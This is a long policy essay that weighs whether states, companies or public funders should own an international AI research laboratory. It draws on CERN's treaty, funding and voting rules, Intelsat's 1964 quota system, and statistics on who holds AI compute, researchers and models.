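# Who should own and run an international AI research body: states, companies or public funders

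## What the body would do, and who holds the compute, researchers and models now

An international AI research body would have several countries, and in some versions companies, pay for AI research together and share the results. Researchers, governments and firms have proposed many versions of such a body over almost a decade. Most of the proposals start from the problem of cost. Leading-edge AI research now takes more computing power than any university, and most states, can buy. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study from Georgetown University, the research group Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, the computing power behind the most notable models has grown about fourfold every year since 2010. The usual precedent for sharing such costs is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which European states founded by treaty in the 1950s.

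People who want an AI counterpart to CERN disagree about whether states, companies or public funders should own it. Others already hold the main resources it would need, a problem that CERN's founders did not face because no company in the 1950s owned a better accelerator. An AI laboratory needs compute (the computing power that trains, tests and runs AI models), researchers who know how to use it and, for much of its work, access to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time. A handful of firms own most of the compute and release most of the frontier models, and about three quarters of leading researchers work in two countries.

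### What the laboratory would be for

Part of the difficulty is that advocates want the laboratory for different jobs, and the jobs need different things.

Building frontier models is the most expensive job the body could take on. It would carry out its own training runs (the large computations that each produce a model) and hold the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, so the body would have to guard them like a state secret and decide which members may use them, and for what.

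Safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable and hard to misuse, costs less because researchers can do much of it on models that somebody else has trained. Their main constraint is getting permission to examine those models.

A more modest idea is to provide compute for academics. The body would run the machines, and university groups would apply for time on them, as astronomers do with a shared telescope. Funders usually count this time in GPU hours (one AI chip running for one hour). The argument for it is that universities have fallen behind in AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the share of the world's AI supercomputing held by governments and academia was falling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field, counted only one notable model from academia in 2025.

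Another job is science for public benefit, meaning models and tools for diseases, languages or regions that bring companies little revenue. This work needs a lot of local knowledge and often no frontier training run.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions, and much of the later debate builds on its division of labour between them. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and two had ties to OpenAI, so the paper partly reflects the view of firms whose help any such body would need. Of the four institutions, one would assess the science, as the UN's climate panel does for climate change, and another would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. Only the other two, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" and an "AI Safety Project", would do laboratory research.

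The Collaborative would spread access to advanced AI. Ho and colleagues gave three reasons why the market might not: private systems may not suit every society's languages and values, firms may price them out of reach, and firms that fear imitation may refuse the deep access that socially useful applications need. The Collaborative could "acquire or develop" systems to fill the gap, so it might or might not train its own. Ho and colleagues thought it could be a partnership of governments and industry that contracts with existing developers for access or funds them to produce suitable technology. Their precedents were Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine purchases for poor countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank. More speculatively, they suggested that states might accept stricter rules on AI in return for membership.

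The proposal for the Collaborative acknowledges two weaknesses. Lack of access to AI may be a small part of what keeps poor countries from benefiting, since education, infrastructure and local business matter as much. General-purpose models also have dangerous uses, so a body that spreads the benefits widely may spread the dangers too. Gavi did not face this problem because measles vaccines are hard to misuse. The proposal concludes that the Collaborative might have to exclude some states or require them to accept safety rules first, which is hard to reconcile with a mission of broad access.

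The AI Safety Project is modelled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment in France. It would have a large supply of compute, its own engineers, and access to leading models under agreements with the firms that made them. Ho and colleagues expected the US and UK governments, the leading laboratories and civil society groups to start it, and broad membership to come later. They said it need not be an organisation of states.

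There are two main objections to a separate safety institute. The first is that safety researchers may do their best work close to the people building the systems, and an institute would pull them away. The proposed remedy was dual appointments. The second is that firms have good commercial reasons to refuse access to their models, because a visitor with enough access could copy the weights, clone the model from its outputs or work out how to reproduce it. But different kinds of research need different levels of access. Teams that design tests of dangerous capabilities, or that attack a model to find its faults, can work through an API, the channel through which paying customers send queries. Teams that study a model's internal workings need the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest model.

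The two institutions overlap more than their names suggest. Ho and colleagues expected a Collaborative to do safety research, and thought it could grow into a leading safety project. The distinction is still useful for the question of ownership, because a safety project can rely on access that firms grant, while a body that wants to build frontier models has to own or rent the means of building them.

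### One label for several proposals

Much of this debate uses the phrase "CERN for AI", which hides these differences. *CERN for AI*, an overview of the proposals by Kohler of the Simon Institute, opens with a line the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in The New York Times in 2017: "I look with envy at my peers in high-energy physics". Marcus envied CERN's size, with its thousands of scientists and billions of dollars.

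Later writers attached the phrase to quite different plans. Brundage, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, uses it in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* for a merger of the world's frontier AI efforts into one highly secure, safe and transparent project. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European laboratory with top researchers and considerable autonomy that would build AI people can trust. It presents the laboratory as an answer to Europe's fragmented markets, scattered investment and thin venture capital, and as a way to carry out a call by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In *CERN for AI*, an earlier report from the same centre, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues give the main benefit they see in the subtitle, "The EU's seat at the table".

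Someone could support one of these proposals and oppose another. Brundage's plan needs the American firms to take part, whereas a European laboratory makes sense partly because those firms are not European. Evidence for or against "a CERN for AI" is therefore of little use unless we know which job the laboratory would do.

### Three forms and five choices

The proposals also differ in legal form, and three forms cover most of them.

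- An **intergovernmental body** is an organisation that states found by treaty. The states are its members and govern it.
- A **company consortium** is a joint venture in which companies, alone or beside governments, put in money or equipment and hold shares or votes.
- A **publicly funded body**, in the sense that matters here, is a laboratory or programme that one government or the EU pays for under existing law, with no new treaty.

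These forms overlap. CERN is intergovernmental, but it is also publicly funded in the ordinary sense, because taxpayers in its member states pay for it. It differs from a publicly funded body in the narrower sense because its treaty gives each member state a seat and makes it hard for any single government to close or redirect it. Consortia can overlap with the other forms too, since governments can buy shares in them. The Frontier AI Collaborative, as a partnership between governments and industry, could take more than one of these forms.

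For that reason it helps to break "form" into five separate choices. The table gives the usual answers for each form, though founders can choose differently.

| Choice | Intergovernmental body | Company consortium | Publicly funded body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A treaty that states sign and ratify | A contract and the company law of some country | An existing statute, agency mandate or EU programme |
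| Money | Contributions from member states | Capital or equipment from companies, sometimes with public money | The budget of one government or of the EU |
| Votes | Member states, equally or by weight | Shareholders, usually by size of stake | The ministry, agency or EU institutions in charge |
| Ownership of results | As the treaty and later rules provide | As the partners negotiate | As the funder's grant or purchasing rules provide |
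| Location | States bargain over the site | Often where a partner already has data centres | Usually inside the funder's territory |

The body's legal basis largely determines how long it takes to set up and how hard it is to change course afterwards. Funding raises the issue of fair return, the rule or expectation that each state gets back contracts or jobs in proportion to what it paid. Fair return keeps parliaments willing to pay, but it can push work towards places that are not the best at it.

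The main alternative to equal votes is weighted voting, which gives members votes in proportion to what they pay or use. Ownership of results covers patents, publications and, for a body that trains models, the weights. Ho and colleagues suggested that their Safety Project publish whatever matters for safety and let members own commercially valuable inventions jointly or license them cheaply. That works for patents but less well for weights, because anyone with a copy of the weights has the whole model.

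The location of a laboratory or data centre matters because it falls under the law of the country it is in, its host state. The host can cut the power, refuse visas or order a search. Treaties commonly limit what a host may do to an international organisation, but they protect the organisation less if it rents its computers from a private cloud company in a third country.

### Compute by country

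The United States has most of the world's AI compute by every available count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, has the newest estimates, which use customs and production records to trace AI chips. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made there, leaving about 18% for everyone else. If Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, relays Epoch's yearly figures correctly, the American share of new compute rose from between 60% and 63% in 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

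Many policy papers still use older shares of about 75% for the United States, 15% for China and under 5% for the EU. The American and Chinese numbers come from Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters as of May 2025, and NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* gives the EU figure from the same analysis. Epoch based the older shares on known clusters and the newer ones on chip shipments, so the difference between them does not show that China's share fell by a third in a year. The cluster data also cover only 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, a website of charts built on them. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same source, treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only systems that Epoch could verify.

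China's compute is the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one based on counting chips and the other on what Chinese models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, meaning the computing power of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to the article, that figure is reliable only to within a factor of ten. Nobody outside China knows how many chips have been smuggled in or how much compute Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled in through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

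Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The Chinese figure of 2.8 million would be about 16% of that, though the dates may not match and the Chinese figure includes chips in other countries. So China may have a tenth or a sixth of the world's AI compute. Either way, it is far behind the United States and probably far ahead of any other single country.

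The world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. This is a problem for anyone planning a laboratory with a fixed budget. At that pace, a body that bought 5% of the total and then stopped buying would have about 1.5% a year later.

### Compute by company

National shares of AI compute can be misleading, because governments own very little of it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

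Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the database behind that estimate, tracks who owns chips, not who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. The owners also use their chips for many other purposes, such as choosing which advertisements to show. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, although their share may grow. The database also leaves out smuggled chips, assigns a large minority of the stock to unnamed "other" owners, and relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates.

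A joint laboratory with enough money could rent compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, without first building data centres. But it would most likely rent from companies that sell their own AI models or have large contracts with firms that do, and those companies would decide which customers get priority when chips run short.

AI chips have even fewer suppliers than owners. Nvidia chips make up more than 60% of the total in Stanford HAI's figures, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates nearly every leading AI chip. A joint laboratory that built its own data centres would not depend on the cloud companies, but it would still compete with other buyers for the same chips.

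### Where the data centres are, and who runs them

A census by University of Oxford researchers shows that AI compute can be located in one country and controlled by a company from another. They counted the "cloud regions", or clusters of linked large data centres, of nine large public cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips. Those 132 were spread across 33 countries, of which 24 had hardware suited to training models and nine had hardware suited only to running them. Brazil was the only host country in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

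Of the 132 AI regions, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the EU. But American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. Even if all six European-run regions were in the EU, foreign companies ran at least 21 of the EU's 27. An American cloud company is subject to American law wherever its servers are, so a laboratory in Frankfurt or Paris that relied on one could have a European host state and still depend on the US government.

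The census leaves out smaller local providers, private data centres that sell no cloud service, and publicly owned supercomputers. It also counts a region with a few thousand chips the same as one with hundreds of thousands. Counts of buildings are a worse guide to AI compute. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China, but warns that these numbers take no account of size, capacity or use, so Germany's higher count does not mean it has more AI compute than China.

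### Where the researchers work

Researchers are less concentrated than chips, and the order of the leading countries may be different. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports on work by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, who tracked researchers with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. About three quarters of them work in China or the United States. China is six percentage points ahead, with roughly 4,100 people against 3,500, whereas in 2022 the United States led by a wide margin. Of those working in China, 97% took their first degree there, while 34% of those working in the United States took theirs in the United States.

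The remaining 2,700 or so people in the sample work elsewhere and are the obvious recruits for a laboratory outside the two leading countries. But the sample covers 10,280 of the 25,677 authors and depends on people who keep detailed profiles of their education and jobs. It also has too many academics and too few industry researchers. Ma and Yang think this affects the picture for Europe but not for China and the United States.

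Stanford HAI uses a much broader count of AI authors and inventors, which excludes China. It finds about 220,500 in the United States, 50,500 in India, 48,500 in Germany, 34,400 in the United Kingdom, 31,500 in Canada and 18,800 in France. Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada and France together have about 60% as many as the United States, a far higher ratio than for compute. The movement of AI researchers and developers into the United States has also fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone, which could make recruiting easier for a body elsewhere.

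Neither count separately covers the few people who have carried out a very large training run, whom a frontier project would need most. Most of them presumably work for the firms that do such runs, and firms that keep their methods secret have little reason to let them publish.

### Who releases the models

Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models released by American organisations in 2025, 30 by Chinese ones and five by South Korean ones. Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong had one each. Industry produced 87 of the 95 models in the data set, or about 92%. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

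"Notable" is a looser term than "frontier". Epoch AI's staff pick the models by hand, because they advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations, so the list is not a complete count. A model whose authors work in two countries can count for both. Training compute is a closer measure of the frontier, and it is more concentrated. Poleg, a commentator who charts Epoch's data, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in that database. Such estimates are getting harder to make because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts, such as the number of parameters or the size of the training data, for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI.

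Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code. The most common form of release was access through an API, which lets customers use a model without seeing its weights. A joint laboratory could study such models from outside, on the seller's terms, but it would need agreements with the firms to look inside the models or learn how they were built.

### The dilemma for the founders

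A group of states could set up the laboratory without the United States, China or their firms. GZERO Media reports that Emmanuel Macron has called for something along these lines, inviting India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and investment in a "third way". The candidates are mostly middle powers, states with real AI capacity but too little to sustain frontier development alone. On the figures above, all countries other than the United States and China together account for about 18% of recent AI compute (some of it owned by American companies), a quarter of the leading researchers and a handful of notable models. A coalition would therefore start well behind the two leaders, and whether it could gather enough from that base is a separate question.

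If the leading states and firms joined, the body could get the compute, researchers and models it needs, but the members supplying them could also control it. If votes followed contributions of compute, a country with 72% would outvote all the others combined. Equal votes would prevent that, but a government could still exert control by refusing an export licence, a cloud company by declining to renew a contract, or a developer by closing off its model.

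How much this matters depends on what the body is meant to do. A programme that gives universities computer time can rent from an American provider, provided the contract is long enough, and a safety project can do useful work through an API while it negotiates for more access. A laboratory meant to build frontier models and make its members less dependent on the present leaders has no such flexibility, because it would have to get its chips and staff from those same countries and companies.

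## The case for a treaty organisation owned by states

Supporters of an intergovernmental body want one because AI research depends on a few firms and two countries. They expect a treaty to keep money coming after the ministers who promised it have left office, and to prevent any one state or company from giving the laboratory orders. They also expect its findings to be taken seriously in countries that would distrust a laboratory run from Washington or Beijing. They cite CERN, which has worked this way for seventy years.

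Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI research laboratories, make this case for Europe. They say that in the early 1950s Europe was losing its best physicists to the United States and no European country could match either superpower alone, so twelve of them pooled their resources to create CERN. They think Europe is in much the same position now, because its scientists work throughout the American AI industry and it relies on systems built elsewhere. Hoos and Irgens have an interest in the outcome, since CAIRNE's laboratories would be natural candidates to staff a new centre and share its money. But readers can check their claims about CERN against CERN's own rules.

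### What CAIRNE wants to copy

CAIRNE credits CERN's success to six attributes:

- An international treaty gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
- No company, country or outside body such as the European Commission controls it directly, and all its money is public.
- Each member state appoints a political delegate and a scientific delegate to the governing body.
- Its funding is large, steady and long-term, because the treaty binds the members.
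- Its people, money and equipment are concentrated in one place.
- Scientists from all the member states come for a while and then take what they have learned back home.

Hoos and Irgens complain that the EU has borrowed CERN's name without any of this. Ursula von der Leyen told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a "CERN of AI". The Commission has since used similar language for the AI gigafactories, a series of supercomputers across Europe, and for AI for Science, which is mostly a bundle of calls for proposals under Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme.

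The complaint looks fair. The supercomputers are on several sites, the calls will be open only for the next few years, and both schemes come from the Commission, one of the bodies that CAIRNE does not want in control. The schemes may still be useful, but they are ordinary publicly funded programmes that are not based on a new treaty, and a later Commission could change or end them.

### Members, votes and staff

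CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953, revised in 1971), could take effect only when seven states had ratified it, including Switzerland as the host. Those states also had to account for at least 75% of the planned contributions, so the organisation could not start with small contributors alone. The Convention entered into force on 29 September 1954.

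CERN now has 25 member states, and a new one can join only if all of them agree. States outside Europe have been able to join since 2010, according to *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN*, a presentation from the organisation's legal service (Favre, 2017). Israel is the only non-European state that is a full member.

The member states govern CERN through its Council. Each may send up to two delegates but has a single vote. By custom, one delegate is an official and the other a scientist, an arrangement CAIRNE admires. The Convention does not mention this, so the founders of an AI body would have to write it into their treaty or hope that the same custom developed. The Council takes ordinary decisions by simple majority. A budget needs two thirds of the states that vote, while a new research programme or the appointment of a director-general needs two thirds of all members. The director-general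 and staff may not take instructions from any government, and each member promises not to try to influence them.

Members can also choose among programmes. Each must join at least one basic programme, but pays only for the programmes it joins and, in most cases, votes only on those. This rule could be useful to an AI body because it would let a government fund safety research without helping to build frontier models.

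CERN's Convention binds its members less tightly than CAIRNE's list suggests. Once it had been in force for seven years, any member state could give notice and leave at the end of the following financial year, unless it had accepted a longer minimum period for a particular programme. CERN can therefore plan far ahead only if its members want to stay. Most have stayed, but a similar treaty would not guarantee that an AI laboratory's members would do the same.

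### Who pays, and what a vote costs

Each member state's share of contributions to CERN is based on its average net national income over the latest three years with available figures. The Council can adjust a state's share in special circumstances, such as low income per head. The original *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, as printed by the UK Foreign Office in 1960, also limited each state's required contribution to 25% of the basic programme. The 1971 revision dropped that limit and let the Council set one for each programme by a two-thirds majority.

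According to CERN's contribution table for 2026, its 25 member states pay CHF 1,232 million between them. Germany, the largest payer, contributes CHF 251.9 million (20.4%), about 120 times as much as Estonia, which contributes CHF 2.1 million (0.17%). Each has one vote in the Council. If a budget needed only a two-thirds majority of states, the 17 smallest payers could pass one against the eight largest, although they contribute less than 23% of the money.

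CERN's member states have equal votes, but its largest contributors have a safeguard against being outvoted on the budget. Budgets go first to a Finance Committee on which every member sits. Under the committee's terms of reference (CERN, 2022), a formal vote to recommend a budget needs the usual two thirds of the states voting. It also needs the support of states that pay 70% of the contributions of all members present, with abstentions counted as votes against. If all 25 members attend, Germany and any one of the United Kingdom, France or Italy can together block the recommendation, because the two pay more than 30% of the contributions.

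The Council is free to ignore the committee, but CERN's *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure*, an undated text that extended the weighted vote to more of the committee's decisions, says the Council had never done so. The weighting is still in use. The cover sheet of CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) required the committee to approve the report by a majority of states that also paid at least 51% of all contributions. So CERN combines equal votes in the Council with something close to weighted voting on money. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, argues that the Council's equal votes stop any single member from abusing its position. That is still true with the weighted vote, because no state pays 30% on its own, but the large payers have more power than the Council's rules suggest.

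CERN has a good record of steady funding. Twenty members paid CHF 1,112 million in 2010, according to CERN's table for that year, and the total for 2026 is somewhat higher. When Russia's invasion left Ukraine, an associate member, unable to pay, CERN's Council waived Ukraine's contributions for 2023 to 2025 and had the full members cover the gap. According to *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, a study by an American law professor (Frazier, 2024), some governments pay their dues from the foreign policy budget, which parliaments cut less often.

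Members' contributions to CERN have been steady but have grown slowly. Their total rose by only 11% between 2010 and 2026, before adjusting for inflation, even with five more states paying. The Council raised contributions for 2026 by 0.39% under a standing indexation rule, according to CERN's record of the Council's December 2025 decisions. AI compute has grown far faster, so such slow growth in funding would be a serious problem for a laboratory meant to train frontier models. A safety laboratory might gain more from knowing its budget in advance than from faster growth.

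CERN is also fairly relaxed about fair return. Frazier notes that members have no guarantee of getting their money back in contracts. CERN still tracks returns, and its *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes seven members as "well balanced" and 18 as "poorly balanced", meaning their firms win less than their share, for supply contracts from March 2026 to February 2027. Germany and the United Kingdom, the two largest payers, are poorly balanced, while the host states, France and Switzerland, are well balanced. The large payers have long accepted this, but they might be less willing to if the contracts were for data centres and chips, which governments now treat as strategic.

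### Publication, immunities and the host states

The 1953 Convention defines CERN's purpose in short, strict terms. CERN does research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", has no concern with military work, and must publish its results or make them generally available. When the members revised the treaty, they kept these terms, along with an exception that lets a state withhold information if it believes sharing it would harm its security. The Convention is looser on private money than CAIRNE's list, because it lets the director-general accept gifts as long as their conditions fit CERN's purposes.

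Legal independence comes mainly from other agreements. CERN signed one with Switzerland in 1955 and another with France in 1965, when its site spread across the border. In 2004 the states concluded the *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (UK Foreign Office, 2007), which extends similar protection to the other countries that have ratified it. Under the Protocol, police and other officials may not enter CERN's buildings without the director-general's consent. Courts cannot hear most cases about its official work, and governments cannot seize its property or inspect its documents. CERN pays no direct taxes or customs duties, and its staff are exempt from immigration restrictions.

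Most of this would be valuable to an AI laboratory. The Protocol covers documents "in whatever form held" and wherever they are, which could plausibly include model weights on a rented server, though not the server itself. The exemption from customs duties would not help if a government refused an export licence for the chips. A host agreement also prevails over the Protocol where the two conflict. States keep the right to take precautions for their own security, and although host states have had little cause to use it against a particle physics laboratory, they could easily find cause with a laboratory that held a powerful AI model.

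### Countries that take part without a vote

CERN's arrangements for non-members matter because the United States is not a member. Ten associate members together pay about CHF 44 million in 2026 but have no vote. One of them, India, pays nine times as much as Estonia, a full member with a vote. Observers, which include the United States and Japan, may attend the Council's open sessions but not vote. According to CERN's guide to participation, CERN has usually given observer status to states that made large contributions to its equipment.

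At the December 1997 session of the CERN Council, the United States became an observer and, according to CERN's timeline, agreed to contribute $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists later discovered the Higgs boson. The American Institute of Physics reported that $331 million would come as parts for the detectors, $110 million as accelerator equipment built by American national laboratories, and $90 million as purchases from American firms. More than 2,100 people from American institutions now use CERN, more than from any member state, according to CERN's *United States of America* page, updated in February 2026.

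An AI body could offer Washington similar terms, and supporters can reasonably say that a treaty organisation can work with the United States without having it as an owner. But CERN had a machine that American physicists wanted to use and that their own country had not built. In AI, the best machines and most of the strongest models are already in the United States, so an American government would have much less reason to pay for a seat without a vote.

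### How far the analogy holds

CERN had rivals, but they were public laboratories, and once most of them were gone, particle physicists had to go to CERN. Frazier recounts that several member states closed their own particle physics laboratories and moved the money and staff to Geneva. In 1992 the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have competed with CERN's machine. Opponents pointed out that CERN was working on a similar collider at roughly an eighth of the cost.

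An international AI laboratory could not expect this, because Google and OpenAI will not close their own laboratories when a treaty body opens, and they already have more compute than it is likely to get. Governments are also reluctant to pool what they have. Frazier cites South Korea's aim to become one of the top three AI powers, French spending on national "champions" and American controls on chip exports to China as signs that states want to keep AI resources for themselves.

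CERN's founders were also a small group of neighbouring countries with similar aims, and they had little to quarrel over. Their measurements of particles could not be sold, and the research had at most a distant connection to weapons. AI research has commercial and military uses from the start, and an AI body would probably need more members than CERN began with, and more varied ones. AI facilities are easier to build in one respect. Chatham House points out that data centres grow in modules, so a new body could add chips in stages, whereas the Large Hadron Collider took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers about a decade to build. But treaty projects can also be delayed for reasons other than engineering, as ITER has been.

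The rule on payment would carry over easily to AI. Income figures exist for every country, and with a formula based on them, members wouldn't have to haggle over the value of a chip or a data set. If the United States joined, the formula would probably assign it far more than a quarter of the cost. The founders would then want something like the old 25% ceiling, and the other members would have to pay the difference.

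The body could also keep equal votes, preferably with CERN's safeguard for large payers. Equal votes work at CERN because members contribute mainly money, which the organisation can spend as it likes, rather than chips or models that a supplier could withdraw.

A treaty body for AI would find it much harder than CERN to publish openly. CERN can publish a result without any of its members losing sales. If an AI body published the weights of a strong model, or a better way to train one, the companies with the most compute could benefit most, and European taxpayers might subsidise the firms they had hoped to depend on less. To avoid that, and the misuse of open weights, the body could publish its papers and keep its weights secret. But CERN's Convention has no rules for sharing such a secret among members, because an accelerator can't be copied the way weights can.

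The same problem affects visiting scientists. CERN had 2,666 staff and 12,370 visiting users at the end of 2023, according to its own figures. The visitors come from over 600 institutes and universities, and their own funding agencies help pay for the experiments. A laboratory that held secret weights could not let in thousands of people a year on those terms. It would have to vet them, and some governments would object to particular nationalities. Frazier gives the example of American law, which bars Japanese citizens from sensitive research sponsored by the US government, although Japan is a close ally. That kind of security would make it hard for scientists to circulate and spread what they learned, as CAIRNE hopes they would.

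### A narrower mission

Defenders of the treaty model can avoid much of this trouble by giving the laboratory a narrower job than building frontier models or holding a monopoly on them. Chatham House describes a version that would focus on safety research and supply things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as tests of how reliably a model behaves, tools for auditors and data sets for detecting bias. These have modest market value and become more useful as more people use them, so the body could publish nearly all of them. In that respect it would resemble CERN more than a laboratory that trained its own models would.

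Chatham House also thinks that an intergovernmental body might be well placed to negotiate access to several companies' models and compare them, which no single company can easily do. But it warns that a body that did not build the most capable systems would depend on the builders for information, would learn of problems late, and might struggle to attract researchers who want to work on the newest models. The companies' superior resources could also give them too much influence over the body. A mix of member states like CERN's offers some protection against that, but CERN has never needed companies' permission to do its research.

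Frazier offers the fullest argument for making "risk research" international. This is open-ended work, done before regulators write rules, to find out what harm AI might do. Frazier argues that it needs money, expertise and independence. An international body could pool money and expertise, and it would be freer to follow the evidence than a national body, which has to serve its government's economic aims. Frazier's main example is the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give American researchers compute and data. The task force that designed it wrote of maintaining "American dominance" in AI, a goal unlikely to attract foreign scientists or persuade foreign companies to share what they know.

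Independence is the strongest of these points. On money, Frazier considers the American plan too small, at $2.6 billion to start and a little under $1 billion a year, but CERN's 25 members together pay only about CHF 1.2 billion a year. A treaty body of that size would not clearly outspend one rich government. On expertise, Frazier relies partly on publication counts up to 2017 to show that talent is spread widely. But a treaty body without China and the United States could draw on only about a quarter of leading researchers, unless it could recruit from outside its member states.

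Frazier concludes that a copy of CERN is "unlikely to work in practice" and prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which experts from many countries review existing research and 195 governments oversee the process. Such a panel costs much less than a laboratory, and governments may be readier to act on findings that they helped to produce. Frazier acknowledges that the IPCC has weaknesses. Its assessments take six or seven years, its authors are volunteers, and in 2017 the United States withdrew about $2 million, nearly half of the panel's yearly operating costs. Meta, which would have an interest in the outcome, helped to fund the series in which Frazier's study appeared, though according to the series its funders had no say over topics or editing.

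A review panel also depends on others to do the experiments. If companies keep their models closed, the panel will have little to review on the questions that matter most, and a treaty laboratory would have the same problem. States could pass laws requiring companies to open their models, but a treaty binds only the states that sign it, and most of these companies are in the United States and China.

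## The case for a consortium in which companies hold a stake

A laboratory set up by treaty that left out the leading AI companies would have to ask them for chips, models and advice. In a consortium, those companies would own part of the laboratory, and supporters expect them to contribute more as owners than they would as suppliers.

A handful of companies own most of the world's AI compute and release most of the frontier models. Anyone with enough money can rent chips, but it is harder to buy the knowledge of how to keep tens of thousands of them working on one training run for months, because most of it is in unpublished code and in the heads of a few engineers. A supplier will deliver what its contract lists, but a company that owns part of the laboratory also gains if the laboratory does well, so it has a reason to lend good people and to warn the other members before they make an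 expensive mistake.

The University of Cambridge paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that governments are very unlikely to take over the companies instead, at least in the United States. Buying the firms at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them for less would meet strong legal and political opposition. A government would also want the firms' willing help, which it would be unlikely to get after seizing them.

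A weakness of this argument is that a company with a stake will contribute money and chips more readily than its methods. If it holds a tenth of the shares, it receives about a tenth of the profit from any secret it reveals, but loses the whole advantage of being the only one to know it. Rules on votes and inventions can reduce this problem. Intelsat, which built the first worldwide system of communications satellites, had detailed rules on both.

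### How Intelsat divided money and votes in 1964

Intelsat began with two agreements, which opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964 and are reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Governments signed the first. The second was for those who would pay for the satellites, and each government could either sign it or name a "communications entity, public or private" to sign instead. Most of the signatories were ministries, post offices or state telephone companies, but the United States named Comsat, a company that Congress had provided for in 1962. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), telecommunications carriers held half of Comsat's shares and the public held the other half, and the US president appointed three of its 15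 directors.

Each signatory's quota determined how much it paid towards an estimated cost of $200 million, how much of the system it owned and how many votes it had. Comsat's quota was 61.0%, the United Kingdom's 8.4%, and France's and West Germany's 6.1% each. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the annex to the agreement has 61.0%.) The founders based the quotas on expected use of the satellites, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought notes that they also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share further. Later members could take up to 17% between them, and everyone else's quota would shrink in proportion, so new members could not push Comsat below about 50.6%.

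The governing committee took ordinary decisions by a majority of votes cast, so Comsat could win any of them alone. The other members could stop it only by staying away, because a meeting needed members with at least 8.5 votes besides Comsat's. For 14 kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, budgets and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. Comsat therefore needed 73.5 votes, which it could reach with the United Kingdom and either France or West Germany.

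The margin fell to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed on certain matters concerning the first satellites after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for good. The United Kingdom alone, with 8.4, fell just short. None of the 14 kinds of decision could pass without Comsat. In practice, according to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

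Comsat also managed the system. It proposed the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and chose most of the contractors. Critics of consortia worry that the largest shareholder will capture the organisation, and Intelsat's founding agreements openly gave Comsat that position. The rules on contracts gave the other members some protection. Comsat had to look for the best equipment at the best price, and it had to try to spread the work in proportion to quotas only when bids were comparable. A joint AI laboratory could copy this mild version of fair return when buying chips and data centres.

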